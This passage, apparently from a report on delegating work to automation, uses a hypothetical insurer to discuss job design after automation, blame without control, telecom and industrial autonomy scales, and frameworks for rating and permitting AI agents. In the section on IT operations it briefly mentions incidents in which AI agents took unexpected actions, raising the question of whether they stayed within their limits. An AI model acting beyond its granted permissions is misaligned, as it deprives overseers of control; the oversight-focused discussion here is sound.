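The second step applies fully to delegation inside organizations. People are left with what Bainbridge calls an "arbitrary collection of tasks", and little thought goes into supporting those tasks. Having more time does not make a badly assembled job coherent.

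The third step involves several abilities. Operators lose the fine control of gain and timing that lets an expert move a process smoothly to a new setting, but claims handlers don't need that skill. Operators also lose knowledge, because people recall best what they use often. A handler can look up a flood exclusion only if she remembers that there might be one. Finally, operators need a current picture of the process. Bainbridge described operators who arrived in the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to form one. A handler can get a picture of one claim by reading the file, but she needs months of handling ordinary claims to sense that a garage's bills have been rising.

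Monitoring is easier in an office than at a display where little happens. Even a highly motivated person cannot watch such a display for more than about half an hour, but an auditor with 20 files to check has something to do all day. Bainbridge also objected that nobody can check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person does. A handler can rework any one claim in 20 minutes, but reworking all 450 automatic claims would take 150 hours a day, or 25 handlers. If the insurer bought the program because its handlers disagreed with one another, a handler's different answer does not show whether the handler or the program is wrong.

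Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. If the claims program cannot reach the current price list, it should stop rather than use last year's prices, because the resulting payments would look normal.

The last irony in "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most investment in training. A department differs from a plant, which keeps its operators however rare the alarms become. If the insurer's exceptions fell from 50 a day to ten, it would probably keep one or two handlers, who would still get regular practice. The department would lose skill mainly because fewer people had it.

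### The jobs at the insurer

The earlier staffing of five covered only exceptions. Adding the audits, a human decision on every refusal and 20 ten-minute calls from policyholders gives the following:

| Job | Daily work | Hours | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception handler | 50 claims | 25 | Few ordinary cases for comparison |
| Auditor | 20 claims paid automatically | 6.7 | More than a week may pass without an error |
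| Signatory | 20 proposed refusals | 6.7 | Answers for a decision that the program drafted |
| Customer contact | 20 calls | 3.3 | Must explain decisions made by others |
| Rule owner | Changes to payment rules | Manager's time | Each choice affects thousands of claims |

The first four jobs take 41.7 hours. Seven handlers would be busy 99 percent of the time, which would make the queue unmanageable, so the insurer needs eight.

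In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) looked at what people in comparable positions need. They interviewed 16 American workers (six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management) at their workplaces for about 90 minutes each. They found AI systems in three roles.

In the *assistant* role, the systems advised doctors, who made the decisions and were responsible for them. Experts wanted brief signals, including warnings about when a system might be unreliable, while trainees needed fuller reasons they could learn from. The systems gave everyone the same output. The insurer's exception handlers and auditors are in much the same position as these doctors.

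When the system acted as an *arbiter*, it approved or refused loans, and bankers explained the result to customers. Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record". One loan officer had two applicants in very similar circumstances. The system approved only one, and the officer could only apologize to the other. Bankers wanted to know which changes would alter the outcome, and they wanted a way to record circumstances the system had missed, such as a bankruptcy caused by medical bills. A customer-contact handler would need the same information and the same way to record missed circumstances.

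The system acted as a *manager* when it assigned work or made recommendations that staff had to justify rejecting. Workers cared less about any single assignment than about patterns, such as why the same colleague always got the same station. They also missed talking to managers and peers, from whom they had learned the job. A program that distributes the insurer's exceptions would also be acting as a manager, even if nobody called it one.

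The interviews suggest that one explanation screen will not serve all five jobs, though they cannot show how common these needs are. Almost all the workers in each role came from one industry, so the differences may be between medicine, banking and management rather than between roles. Lee and colleagues published the other half of the same sessions in 2024, so the workers were describing older systems. Most of these systems scored, flagged or scheduled, and did not carry a case through many steps as an AI agent would.

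### Where beginners learn

New claims handlers used to start with simple claims, such as dented car doors. At level 7 the program pays those claims, so a newcomer's first claim may be one the program could not settle. Bainbridge foresaw this problem in industrial plants, where the first people to monitor the automation had once run the process by hand. The new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

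Some exceptions are still easy enough for a beginner, such as finding a missing page of a policy, but that teaches her little about what a door should cost. The program may not be able to teach her either. One doctor told Lee and colleagues that the tools had been too opaque to help during her training, and that she learned to use them only after developing her own judgment by other means.

Classroom teaching is a poor substitute for practice, since according to Bainbridge this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. But she also thought that a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behavior of a process. An insurer can use its closed claims as one. Trainees can settle old claims and compare their answers with the results, and their mistakes do no harm. But the archive gradually goes out of date, and for policies introduced after the automation it will contain mostly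 the program's own decisions. Trainees therefore also need some live routine claims.

### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having limited control. This protects the system's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

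One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, and the operators, misled by another reading, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error and gave less attention to the designers of the control room, or to the managers who had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but objects to treating their actions as the whole explanation.

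At the insurer, the signatory is the most exposed. If the rule owner misreads an exclusion and the program drafts 20 wrong refusals, all 20 letters carry the signatory's name, not the rule owner's.

Elish's evidence comes from famous accidents and their press coverage, and newspapers rarely report a wrong refusal. The bankers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had to face customers over decisions they did not make, which is milder than taking legal blame. Lee and colleagues also cite *Caught in the Loop* (2026), by Özdemir, Alizadeh and others, which found that frontline supervisors took on accountability for algorithmic outcomes they could neither fully understand nor contest. People in ordinary workplaces are therefore also held accountable for decisions they don't control, though this seldom leads to an inquiry.

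### A procedure for designing the jobs, and its price

An insurer could design the remaining jobs in five steps. The costs below use its pay of $50 per productive hour.

1. *List the leftovers.* Two experienced handlers spend ten days watching colleagues and writing down everything the program will not do. This costs $6,000 once, and it has to happen before the other handlers leave. The list should include habits that nobody can explain. Hirose studied one in Japanese steelmaking, where engineers ease congestion by changing the share of material that skips storage. In a simulation the adjustment rescued the whole process only at the right moment. When it came too early it had no lasting effect, and when it came too late it helped only part of the process. The simulation relied on settings chosen by judgment, but it shows why "adjust the flow" would be an inadequate entry on a list.

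2. *Group them into coherent jobs.* Instead of employing a full-time auditor, the insurer could give each of the eight handlers about six exceptions a day and two or three each of audits, refusals and calls. A handler who refuses a claim would also take the policyholder's call about it, and a colleague would audit her refusals. If switching between kinds of work costs each person ten minutes a day, the price is about $16,700 a year.

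3. *Reserve routine cases for practice.* Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Audits can do this at no extra cost if handlers settle the claim themselves before they see what the program paid. Trainees need more. Nine live claims a day at 40 minutes each fill a trainee's day, and 125 days of this cost $37,500 in pay plus about $4,700 for a colleague to spend five minutes checking each claim. With one trainee every two years, that is about $21,000 a year.

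4. *Match authority to responsibility.* A handler who answers for a decision should be able to challenge the rule behind it as well as refuse the single case. The insurer might let any handler suspend a payment rule for a day. If one needless suspension a month delays 50 claims and each needs a rental car at $30, this costs $18,000 a year. Where the insurer won't grant the authority, it should move the responsibility to the rule owner.

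5. *Rehearse manual operation.* Four days a year, the insurer switches the program off. Eight handlers should settle 144 claims, and the rehearsal will show whether they can, which claims they take first and whether they can open a policy without the program. Catching up on the day's usual work costs up to $2,400 each time, or $9,600 a year.

The yearly costs come to about $65,000, or 11 percent of what the insurer pays its eight handlers.

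### When a firm may let the skill go

An economist might reply that a firm has no duty to preserve a skill it seldom needs. Trainees and rehearsals cost the insurer $30,600 a year, or $153,000 over five years. If they keep the time for a manual claim at 20 minutes instead of 30, the eight handlers could settle 480 more claims in a ten-day outage. With one such outage in five years, the insurer would spend about $320 per additional claim, which is too much for most claims for minor damage such as a dented door.

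Bainbridge offers some support for this reply, suggesting that where a process is simple and cheap to shut down, the straightforward solution is to do so automatically, without relying on an operator's skill. The insurer could similarly let small claims wait until the vendor repairs the program.

The reply is weaker where the insurer uses the same skill every day. Handlers who cannot value a car door cannot audit the program, and if the insurer stops training people, it will eventually have nobody to settle its exceptions. It could hire experienced people from competitors, but only while some competitor still trains them. The calculation also counts only the insurer's costs, not those of a family waiting for a place to live.

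A firm can choose to maintain only part of the skill. If 20 claims a day are urgent, two handlers can settle them by hand even at 30 minutes per claim, so the insurer could limit rehearsals to urgent claims and to a few people. It should then tell the other handlers that they are no longer its safeguard against a failure, and stop asking them to sign for decisions they no longer know how to check.

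## Rating whole operations: scales used in telecom networks, IT operations and process plants

The insurer can describe every job and decision in its claims department, but it has no industry scale for rating the department as a whole. Such scales exist for telecom networks, computer systems and chemical plants. Telecom operators have gone furthest in using them and now obtain certificates for their levels.

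### Six levels for a telecom network

TM Forum is an association of network operators and their suppliers. TM Forum's *Autonomous Networks* (2019) set out a framework and levels for running a network with less human work. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) assigns five kinds of work to people, the system or both:

| Level | Execution | Awareness | Analysis | Decision | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
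| 0. Manual | People | People | People | People | People |
| 1. Assisted | Both | Both | People | People | People |
| 2. Partial | System | Both | Both | People | People |
| 3. Conditional | System | System | Both | Both | People |
| 4. High | System | System | System | System | Both |
| 5. Full | System | System | System | System | System |

Suppose a radio mast stops carrying calls. Awareness is noticing that the calls have stopped, analysis is tracing the fault to a crashed controller, decision is choosing to restart the controller remotely rather than send a technician, and execution is restarting it. These four resemble the stages of the four-function model. Intent is the goal behind them, for example that no customer should lose service for more than ten minutes. At level 4 a person still states such goals, and the system works out how to meet them.

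As the levels rise, the system takes over execution first and goals last. The insurer automated in a different order. Its program collects documents and checks coverage, but a handler still releases the money. That arrangement doesn't fit any row of the table, because the system does all the execution from level 2 upward.

3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, uses the same division of work with slightly different level names. Its *Framework approach for evaluating autonomous network levels* adds that a decision that a person has reviewed overrides the system's decision at every level, including level 5. The framework does not specify how people and the system collaborate on shared tasks. A network where an engineer must approve each repair and one where the engineer has a minute to veto it could both be rated level 3, so the telecom scale can fail to distinguish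 levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has its own standard for rating networks, *Framework for evaluating intelligence levels of future networks including IMT-2020* (2020). The standard applies its rating method to several example uses.

The numbering from 0 to 5 follows the driving levels in J3016, a standard the engineering association SAE International first published in 2014. Telecoms Tech News' *Level 4 autonomous networks explained* (2026) notes that the telecom framework takes its structure from self-driving cars. TM Forum's "partial", "conditional", "high" and "full" are also SAE's words for levels 2 to 5.

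SAE's driving standard specifies who must respond when the automation can't continue, but TM Forum's telecom table leaves this out. At SAE level 3 a driver must take over on request, while at level 4 the car must reach a safe state without the driver's help, within the conditions it was built for. TM Forum's design for level 4 fault management includes notifying staff to take over manually if necessary. A level 4 network may therefore depend on a person where a level 4 car is not allowed to.

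### How an average hides a manual step

TM Forum first rates individual scenarios rather than a whole network. A scenario is one process in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio access network (the masts and equipment that connect phones). An evaluator answers a weighted questionnaire about each kind of work. One sample question, worth 5 percent, is whether the system collects fault data automatically. The possible answers, from best to worst, are that the system does so by itself, that people wrote the collection rules, that people choose the data each time, and that people use the system to collect it.

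ETSI's *GR ENI 010* (2024), a report from a European standards body, publishes a formula for a similar rating. Each of five dimensions receives a score from 0 to 5, and the overall score is their weighted sum:

score = weight₁ × score₁ + weight₂ × score₂ + … + weight₅ × score₅

The dimensions differ somewhat from TM Forum's, but the arithmetic works for both. For example, an operator's radio fault management might be at level 4 except that an engineer still chooses every repair without help.

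| Work | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | 25 percent | 4 | 1.0 |
| Analysis | 30 percent | 4 | 1.2 |
| Decision | 10 percent | 0 | 0 |
| Execution | 25 percent | 4 | 1.0 |
| Intent | 10 percent | 4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 100 percent | | 3.6 |

If decisions had a weight of 30 percent instead, the same operation would score 2.8. ETSI suggests expert experience as one way to set the weights, so two groups of experts could give the same network scores that differ by most of a level.

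If the operator has three other scenarios at 4.0, its average is 3.9, yet every radio repair waits for an engineer. If the automatic steps take six minutes and the engineer needs 54 minutes to get to a screen and choose, customers are without service for an hour. The engineer's step causes nine-tenths of that delay but barely affects the score. The lowest score of any step would be more informative here than the average. The average also treats ranks as amounts, the same flaw described earlier for the ten-level scale.

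Real targets use such averages. Computer Weekly's *Telefónica accelerates its transformation to autonomous networks* (2026) describes a weighted indicator that combines parts of the network, processes and countries, with a target of 3.75 by 2028. With equal weights, 3.75 could mean that a quarter of the operations are at level 3 and the rest at level 4, or that one in 16 is entirely manual and the rest are at level 4.

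Scores also depend on what the evaluator counts. ETSI scores decision-making by the share of the work the system does. A share of 75 to 90 percent earns a 3, more than 90 percent earns a 4, and all of it earns a 5. If an operation makes 10,000 decisions a day, a system that handles 91 percent leaves 900 to people and one that handles 99.9 percent leaves ten, but both score 4. TM Forum's level 4 target for fault management counts kinds of fault instead. An operator must handle at least 90 percent of them automatically, which it could do while still handling its most common fault manually.

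### Who has claimed level 4

In 2024, two dozen operators tried TM Forum's questionnaire on themselves. In the second round, fault management averaged 2.8 in radio networks and 2.5 in core networks, the central systems that route calls and data. TM Forum called these levels relatively low, given that some of the same operators had committed to level 4 by 2025. Claims of level 4 began to arrive the following year:

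- *TDC NET, Denmark (June 2025).* According to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*, this was the first level 4 certificate. It covers saving energy in the radio network, where software from the equipment maker Ericsson cut the energy needed per gigabyte by about 5 percent in the part of the network it targeted.
- *True, Thailand (2025).* TelecomTV's *Thai telco True boasts level 4 automation* reports a validated 4.0 in two scenarios, saving energy in the radio network and keeping individual services up to standard.
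- *DNB, Malaysia (2025 and 2026).* DNB's first validation was for 5G service quality. The second, reported in Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026), covers three of five categories of radio fault. DNB puts these three at 98 percent of its daily incidents.
- *NBN Co, Australia (June 2026).* Telecoms Tech News reports a validated 4.0 for one service in the fixed wireless network. The system deals with a weather condition that bends radio signals. It predicts the trouble, finds the cause, makes a correction and can reverse it.
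- *Telefónica, in Spain, Germany and Brazil (end of 2025).* TelecomTV's *Telefónica advances autonomous network plan, activates edge sites* (2026) lists 12 uses that the company calls level 4, including planning fiber routes and changing software on its internet network.
- *China Mobile (by March 2026).* The company says that it reached level 4 in its network operations centers and cut back-office maintenance staff there by more than 30 percent, according to Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* (2026).

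These claims were not all checked in the same way. TM Forum validated the scenarios at TDC NET, True, DNB and NBN Co. The ratings for Telefónica's first two level 4 uses were based on TM Forum's questionnaire, according to a company director quoted in TM Forum's *Validated Progress, Proven Value* (2025), and the list of 12 comes from the company itself. China Mobile helped pilot the validation service, but its savings figures are also self-reported.

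In the validation process described in TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025), an evaluator trained by TM Forum assesses the scenario and submits the result, which TM Forum then checks. TM Forum calls this an independent audit. It is more independent than an operator grading itself, but TM Forum's members include the operators that want certificates and the suppliers that sell them the software. For the insurer, this would be like having its departments certified by a trade body whose members are insurers and claims-software vendors.

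The test laboratory EANTC co-signed the 2024 blueprint but had doubts about self-assessment. In *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*, it wondered whether operators would answer conservatively or with their marketing in mind. EANTC's own test of Huawei equipment had given scores of 4.0 for setting up services, 3.6 for handling faults and 3.8 for optimization. According to Fierce Network, TM Forum also concluded in its March 2026 report that its questionnaire was too subjective and too high-level.

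It is also easy to read too much into the number of certificates. TM Forum (2025) announced that it had awarded 48 by November of that year, but that total combines levels 2, 3 and 4. Surveys that rate whole companies find much lower levels, and their figures differ. In TM Forum's survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 percent put their company at level 3 or above overall. An Accenture study found 79 percent of operators at level 0 or 1. The foreword to IBM's *Navigating autonomous networks* puts the share running highly autonomous networks at 6 percent. An operator can hold a valid level 4 certificate and still be at level 2 overall, so an outsider needs to know which process the certificate covers and how often the work falls outside it.

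At NBN Co, the system runs without human intervention in what Ericsson calls the standard operational flow. Telecoms Tech News reports that the research firm TeckNexus, which follows 50 operators, found none that had stopped using human reviewers for exceptions. People are therefore still on duty at level 4, and the certificate doesn't show how many are needed.

### IBM's five levels for computer systems

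IBM had tried something similar two decades earlier. In 2001 it warned that companies' computer systems were becoming too complex for people to run, and proposed "autonomic computing", after the nervous system that regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Such systems would configure, repair, optimize and protect themselves. IBM described five levels on the way there:

1. *Basic:* staff set up, watch and repair each machine separately.
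2. *Managed:* tools gather information from many machines onto fewer screens.
3. *Predictive:* the system recognizes patterns and recommends actions.
4. *Adaptive:* the system takes those actions itself.
5. *Autonomic:* the system runs according to business goals that people set and change.

Level 2 covers gathering information without offering options, which the ten-level scale leaves out. Level 5 resembles TM Forum's level 4, because people still supply the goals. A later IBM version separately rated how much the system did and how much it controlled, from part of one machine to a whole business system. The separate ratings distinguish a highly automated tool on one server from an automated company.

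The method behind the levels was a loop, which IBM's Jeffrey Kephart and David Chess described in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). Suppose an online shop slows down during a sale. The software *monitors* response times, *analyzes* them and finds too few servers for the number of visitors, *plans* to add two, and *executes* the plan by starting them. All four steps draw on shared knowledge, such as the shop's policies and records of earlier sales. The loop then repeats, and monitoring can show within minutes whether the two servers were enough.

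By the early 2010s, IBM had largely stopped using its name for the program in marketing, and had dropped the levels too. Researchers still use the loop to design software that adapts to its surroundings, and cloud services apply the same idea when they add and remove servers automatically. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running software across many machines, keeps comparing what an engineer asked for with what is running. If she asked for ten copies of a program and one fails, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement without waiting for her. Companies adopted this kind of automation one job at a time, mostly without assessing which of IBM's levels they had reached.

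AI agents now handle parts of the loop that used to need an engineer. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, introduced in 2025, can investigate a fault in a cloud service and either propose a repair for approval or carry it out, depending on the permissions the customer sets. So the same agent could be at IBM's level 3 for deleting a database and level 4 for restarting a server. Older software mostly chose among responses that engineers had written beforehand. An agent can put together a response that nobody has tested, so a level based on how it handled familiar faults is weaker evidence of how it will handle an unfamiliar one.

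TelecomTV's *Autonomous networks are one thing* argues, after recent incidents in which agents took unexpected actions, that operators need to be able to prove what an agent did, why, and whether it stayed within its limits. None of the five levels requires such a record.

### Thirty-five days at a chemical plant

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, publishes a scale for process plants, which turn raw materials into products such as fuel or rubber. The scale also runs from 0 to 5: manual, semi-automated, automated, semi-autonomous, autonomous orchestration and autonomous operations. At level 3, some equipment runs itself while people coordinate the plant. At level 4, the system also coordinates the plant, and at level 5 the plant operates without human involvement.

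In early 2022, Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI program control a distillation column at a plant in Japan for 35 consecutive days. A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. This one had to maintain product quality and a safe liquid level while using as much as possible of a varying supply of waste heat. Conventional automatic controls couldn't manage this combination, so operators had been adjusting the valves by hand. The program used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions. It trained on a simulator, where mistakes couldn't spoil real product.

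The trial automated difficult human judgment, which is more impressive than automating a routine task. But it covered only one column, and people kept running the rest of the plant. That is closest to level 3 on Yokogawa's scale, although readers of press reports about an AI running a chemical plant could easily assume level 5. The trial's 35 days are also a short time for judging failures, since a controller that fails once a year on average has about a 91 percent chance of running that long without failing (e^(−35/365)).

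The later record is therefore more persuasive. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the program permanently in 2023 after about a year of use through changing seasons, and the companies reported that the plant used 40 percent less steam than under manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa announced that several such agents were helping to control gas treatment at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. These results come from the seller and its customers, who had good reason to publish them, and reports of abandoned trials would be much harder to find.

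### What each industry rates, and how failures count

| | Telecom networks | IT operations | Process plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the rating | One process in one part of the network, sometimes averaged over the company | A company's computer systems and how staff run them | A piece of equipment or a whole plant |
| Usual rater | The operator or a trained evaluator, with optional validation by TM Forum | The company or its supplier | The owner or its supplier |
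| Treatment of failures | Separate performance figures, which can cast doubt on a level | Separate records of outages and repair times | Separate records of product quality, shutdowns and accidents |

None of these scales lowers a system's level just because the system fails. ETSI comes closest, because after calculating a level, the evaluator checks whether the operation also meets a performance target for that level. If it doesn't, the result is "not convincing". For software that plans where to add network capacity, the suggested accuracy is 90 percent at level 2, 92 percent at level 3 and 95 percent at level 4. A claims department could use the same rule and wait to call payments level 4 until an audit of randomly chosen claims showed an agreed accuracy.

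ETSI also separates responsibility for a decision from liability for errors. Responsibility falls to whoever makes the final decision, which may be the network, while liability stays with the operator and is not part of the rating. TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics* describes a meeting where members agreed that level 4 would earn trust only with evidence of results, such as shorter repair times. The ITU has a separate standard, *Y.3063* (2025), for measuring the effectiveness of autonomous networks. Its indicators include service delivery and network quality.

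### Why networks are easier to rate than claims

These scales are workable mostly because of the operations they rate. Network operators can measure the result of a repair almost at once, because calls either go through or they don't. When the insurer's program pays $900 for a car door, there is no comparable check, because the payment would go through just as well if the right amount were $600.

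Network operators can also undo many mistakes. NBN Co's system can automatically restore the previous settings, which limits the damage from a wrong decision that no person reviewed. The insurer can reverse a payment if the garage cooperates, but it can't restore the weeks a family spent without a home after a wrongful refusal.

A shared scale also depends on the work being much the same across companies. Telecom operators in Denmark and Malaysia buy equipment from the same few manufacturers and follow the same 3GPP standards, so "radio fault management" means roughly the same thing to both. Two insurers, however, may sell different policies under different laws, and one may deliberately be more generous than the other. If a department at each were rated level 4, that would be weak evidence that they had delegated the same decisions.

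Unlike a broken cable, the people an organization deals with may change their behavior in response to a program's rules. A garage may do so because the program has a tolerance of 3 percent, and a supplier may raise its prices once it learns that a purchasing program accepts the second-lowest bid. Policyholders and suppliers also have their own rights and interests, so the operation's owner can't be the only judge of whether a decision was good.

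The advantage of networks has limits. TM Forum accepts that a level 4 system may be unable to settle a conflict between goals, such as better service and lower energy use. Attackers adapt to a network's defenses much as garages adapt to payment rules. EANTC described automatic optimization as still experimental in most parts of the network, because its mistakes could do harm and AI is hard to predict in situations outside its training. Operators need their networks most in those situations. One of TM Forum's level 4 scenarios, handling complaints about home broadband, involves dissatisfied customers as well as faulty equipment.

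Averaging causes more trouble in claims than in networks because claims differ so much in value. Suppose the insurer's 450 automatic claims are roughly at telecom level 4, and its 50 exceptions, where a handler decides and the program pays, are at level 2. Weighted by number of claims, the department scores 3.8. Weighted by money, with the automatic claims averaging $1,000 and the exceptions $20,000, it scores 2.6. A telecom operator must also choose weights, but it can publish a separate score for radio faults that others can compare with their own.

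The insurer would do better to rate specific scenarios than to use a company average. It could rate payments for minor car damage under $1,000, with a fixed price list and a refund agreement with the garages, and leave disputed injuries unrated. Similarly, in purchasing, reordering printer paper when the stock falls below ten boxes is a loop much like IBM's, with a clear measurement and a cheap correction, while choosing a supplier for the next five years has neither.

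## Rating AI agents at work in a firm

A program that reorders paper when ten boxes are left follows a written rule. An AI agent works out its own steps toward a goal, so its buyer can't predict what it will do from a list of rules. Suppose the insurer replaces its claims program with an agent that can read emails, search the policy archive, write to garages and send payments. Depending on its settings, the agent could advise a claims handler or settle the claim itself. Researchers published several scales for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. Some rate the agent, while others rate what a firm permits or what users let the agent do.

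Vendors disagree on what an agent is. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's definition, systems that accomplish tasks independently, with Anthropic's, systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. The insurer's old rule-based program would arguably meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Two vendors who use the same scale and each offer a "level 4 agent" may therefore be selling quite different software.

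### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) rates an agent by how far its developer designed it to work without its user, and names each level after the user's role. The table applies these roles to the car door claim, and its last column gives the rough equivalent of each level on the ten-level scale.

| User's role | What the agent does | What the handler can do | Nearest of the ten levels |
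|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Looks up the price of a door when she asks | Direct all the work | 2 to 5, or 1 in the wording of 1978 |
| 2. Collaborator | Checks the policy while she calls the garage | Edit the plan, swap tasks or take over | Differs from task to task |
| 3. Consultant | Plans and does the work, and asks her whether the photograph looks right | Comment, pause the agent and request changes | 6 or 7 |
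| 4. Approver | Settles the claim, and stops only if it gets stuck or reaches a consequential step | Approve or reject at those stops | 5 at the stops, 7 or 8 elsewhere |
| 5. Observer | Settles the claim and keeps a log | Read the log or shut the agent down | About 8 |

An approver in Feng and colleagues' sense sees only the cases where the agent stops, whereas a handler at level 5 of the ten-level scale approves every payment. If the agent stops on 50 of the day's 500 claims, the handlers have no part in the other 450. Feng and colleagues also list two unsolved problems at the approver level: users may approve without looking, and an agent may not recognize which of its actions are consequential.

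The ten-level scale also doesn't show who starts the work. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, separate the authority to carry out a task from the authority to break it into smaller tasks, start new ones and change how the participants work together. They match their own five levels to ranges of the ten-level scale. An agent that only executes assigned tasks falls at 5 or 6, and one that also starts tasks within its assigned scope falls at 6 or 7. At the insurer, an agent that only pays for a dented door and one that also opens an inquiry into the garage could both be at level 6. Hasan and colleagues say autonomy depends on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so a level given for an agent without those details is incomplete.

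### Testing a claimed role

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" to find an agent's level. The tester first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds help in each round until the agent reaches a required success rate. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level.

The insurer could try this with 200 closed claims and require 98 percent correct settlements:

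1. Working alone, the agent settles 186 correctly, or 93 percent, so it is not at level 5.
2. With a handler to approve or reject its proposals, it settles 192, or 96 percent.
3. With a handler whom it can also consult about doubtful documents, it settles 197, or 98.5 percent. Its level is 3.

The test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it gets. Another agent that never asked for help and was right 93 percent of the time would also fail the first round, yet in daily use it would pay every claim on its own. The insurer needs the test to choose an agent's role and its logs to check whether the agent keeps to that role.

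Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. A new tool or a new environment would invalidate the certificate. This rule would help an insurer whose supplier updates the agent overnight, although somebody would have to pay for a new evaluation each time.

### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

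*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between ability and authority to AI agents at ExxonMobil, where the researchers work. They praise the roles Feng and colleagues define but object that that framework has no procedure for choosing one. Their own framework gives each system two ratings, C for what it can do and A for what the company allows it to do.

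| Rank | Capability (C) | Permission (A) | People's part at that permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns a result when called, such as recognizing a pattern | Single tasks, each started by a person | "Hands on": do the work |
| 2 | Reasons well enough to advise | Recommendations only | "Instructions on": instruct the agent, decide and act |
| 3 | Plans, uses tools and completes a task that a person has defined | Work in several steps, with approval, a way to reverse it or other protection against harm | "Eyes on": supervise |
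| 4 | Plans and completes an open-ended job from a goal | The same kind of job within fixed limits, without approval of each step, even if some steps are irreversible | "Mind on": set goals and limits |
| 5 | Runs a whole operation, monitors it and adapts | Decisions across an operation, within a policy | "Mind off": set the policy |

A flowchart connects the two ratings:

1. Reviewers rate the capability of the whole system. This sets a ceiling, so a C4 system can have at most A4.
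2. They consider the possible impact, whether people can reverse the system's actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. ExxonMobil uses the risk questionnaire it already had for other AI projects.
3. If the risk is acceptable, the company deploys the system at that permission. If not, the reviewers consider a lower one.
4. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the company does not deploy the system in its current form, and the developers must redesign it.

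Zheng, Dong and colleagues expect companies to keep most real uses at A1 to A3, but they give no count of actual deployments to support this forecast.

Their main example is a group of agents that finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. An engineer types a request such as "find and fix data gaps". A supervising agent sends the request to specialized agents, which locate the gap, read the logs to find its cause and start a job to fill it. Each specialized agent is at C3, but together they turn a goal into a plan and complete it, so reviewers rated the system C4.

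ExxonMobil nevertheless runs it at A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt the data that other systems use or waste a lot of computing power, so a person approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. A3 seemed safe enough because engineers can compare the results with the true data and each specialized agent usually takes only three or four steps. Zheng, Dong and colleagues add that the system could run at A2, with people carrying out the repairs, and move to a higher or lower level later without a new capability rating.

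A second system answers engineers' questions about oil and gas wells, an area in which staff review about 20,000 field reports a year. Reviewers rated it C3 but restricted it to advice (A2). Nobody can check its conclusions against a known answer, and a company can't easily take back the wrong equipment once it is down a well.

The insurer could use the same reasoning if its new agent is at C4. At A4, the agent would refuse claims without review, and a wrongful refusal is hard to undo. At A3, handlers would have to approve any refusal, but the agent could make small payments without review because the garages have agreed to refund mistakes.

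Refusals and payments in that arrangement both count as A3, although a refusal needs approval first and a payment doesn't. A3 thus covers both sides of the line between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. The insurer would have to record whether approval, reversal or some other protection justifies each A3 rating.

The ceiling is more debatable. Michigan's fraud program followed decision trees and could not plan, so it would probably have rated C1 or C2. The ceiling would then have barred it from making findings alone, which counts in the framework's favor. But the ceiling would also stop the insurer's old program from paying minor claims by itself, however accurate it was. Feng and colleagues allow a less capable agent to work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng, Dong and colleagues make a similar allowance in their text, which is hard to reconcile with the ceilings in their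 table. For a narrow task, a record of accuracy on that task is probably a better reason to let an agent work alone than a general ability to plan.

The two examples show how ExxonMobil reached its decisions, but not whether those decisions were right. Zheng, Dong and colleagues report no before-and-after error rates and leave the question of how much ratings vary to future work. The insurer could measure part of that variation with little effort by asking two managers to rate the same ten systems separately.

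### From a level to a list of controls

A firm that has given an agent a permission rating must still decide what monitoring and paperwork the agent needs. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) attaches controls to three tiers of risk. An assessor first picks one of Feng and colleagues' levels. Levels 1 and 2 point to low risk, 3 and 4 to medium, and 5 to high. The assessor then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its authority to act, the sensitivity of its data and how far people can reverse its actions.

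| Tier | Scores | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| Medium | The highest score is 2 | Limits on behavior, a kill switch, enhanced monitoring |
| High | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at level 5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly approval by the board |

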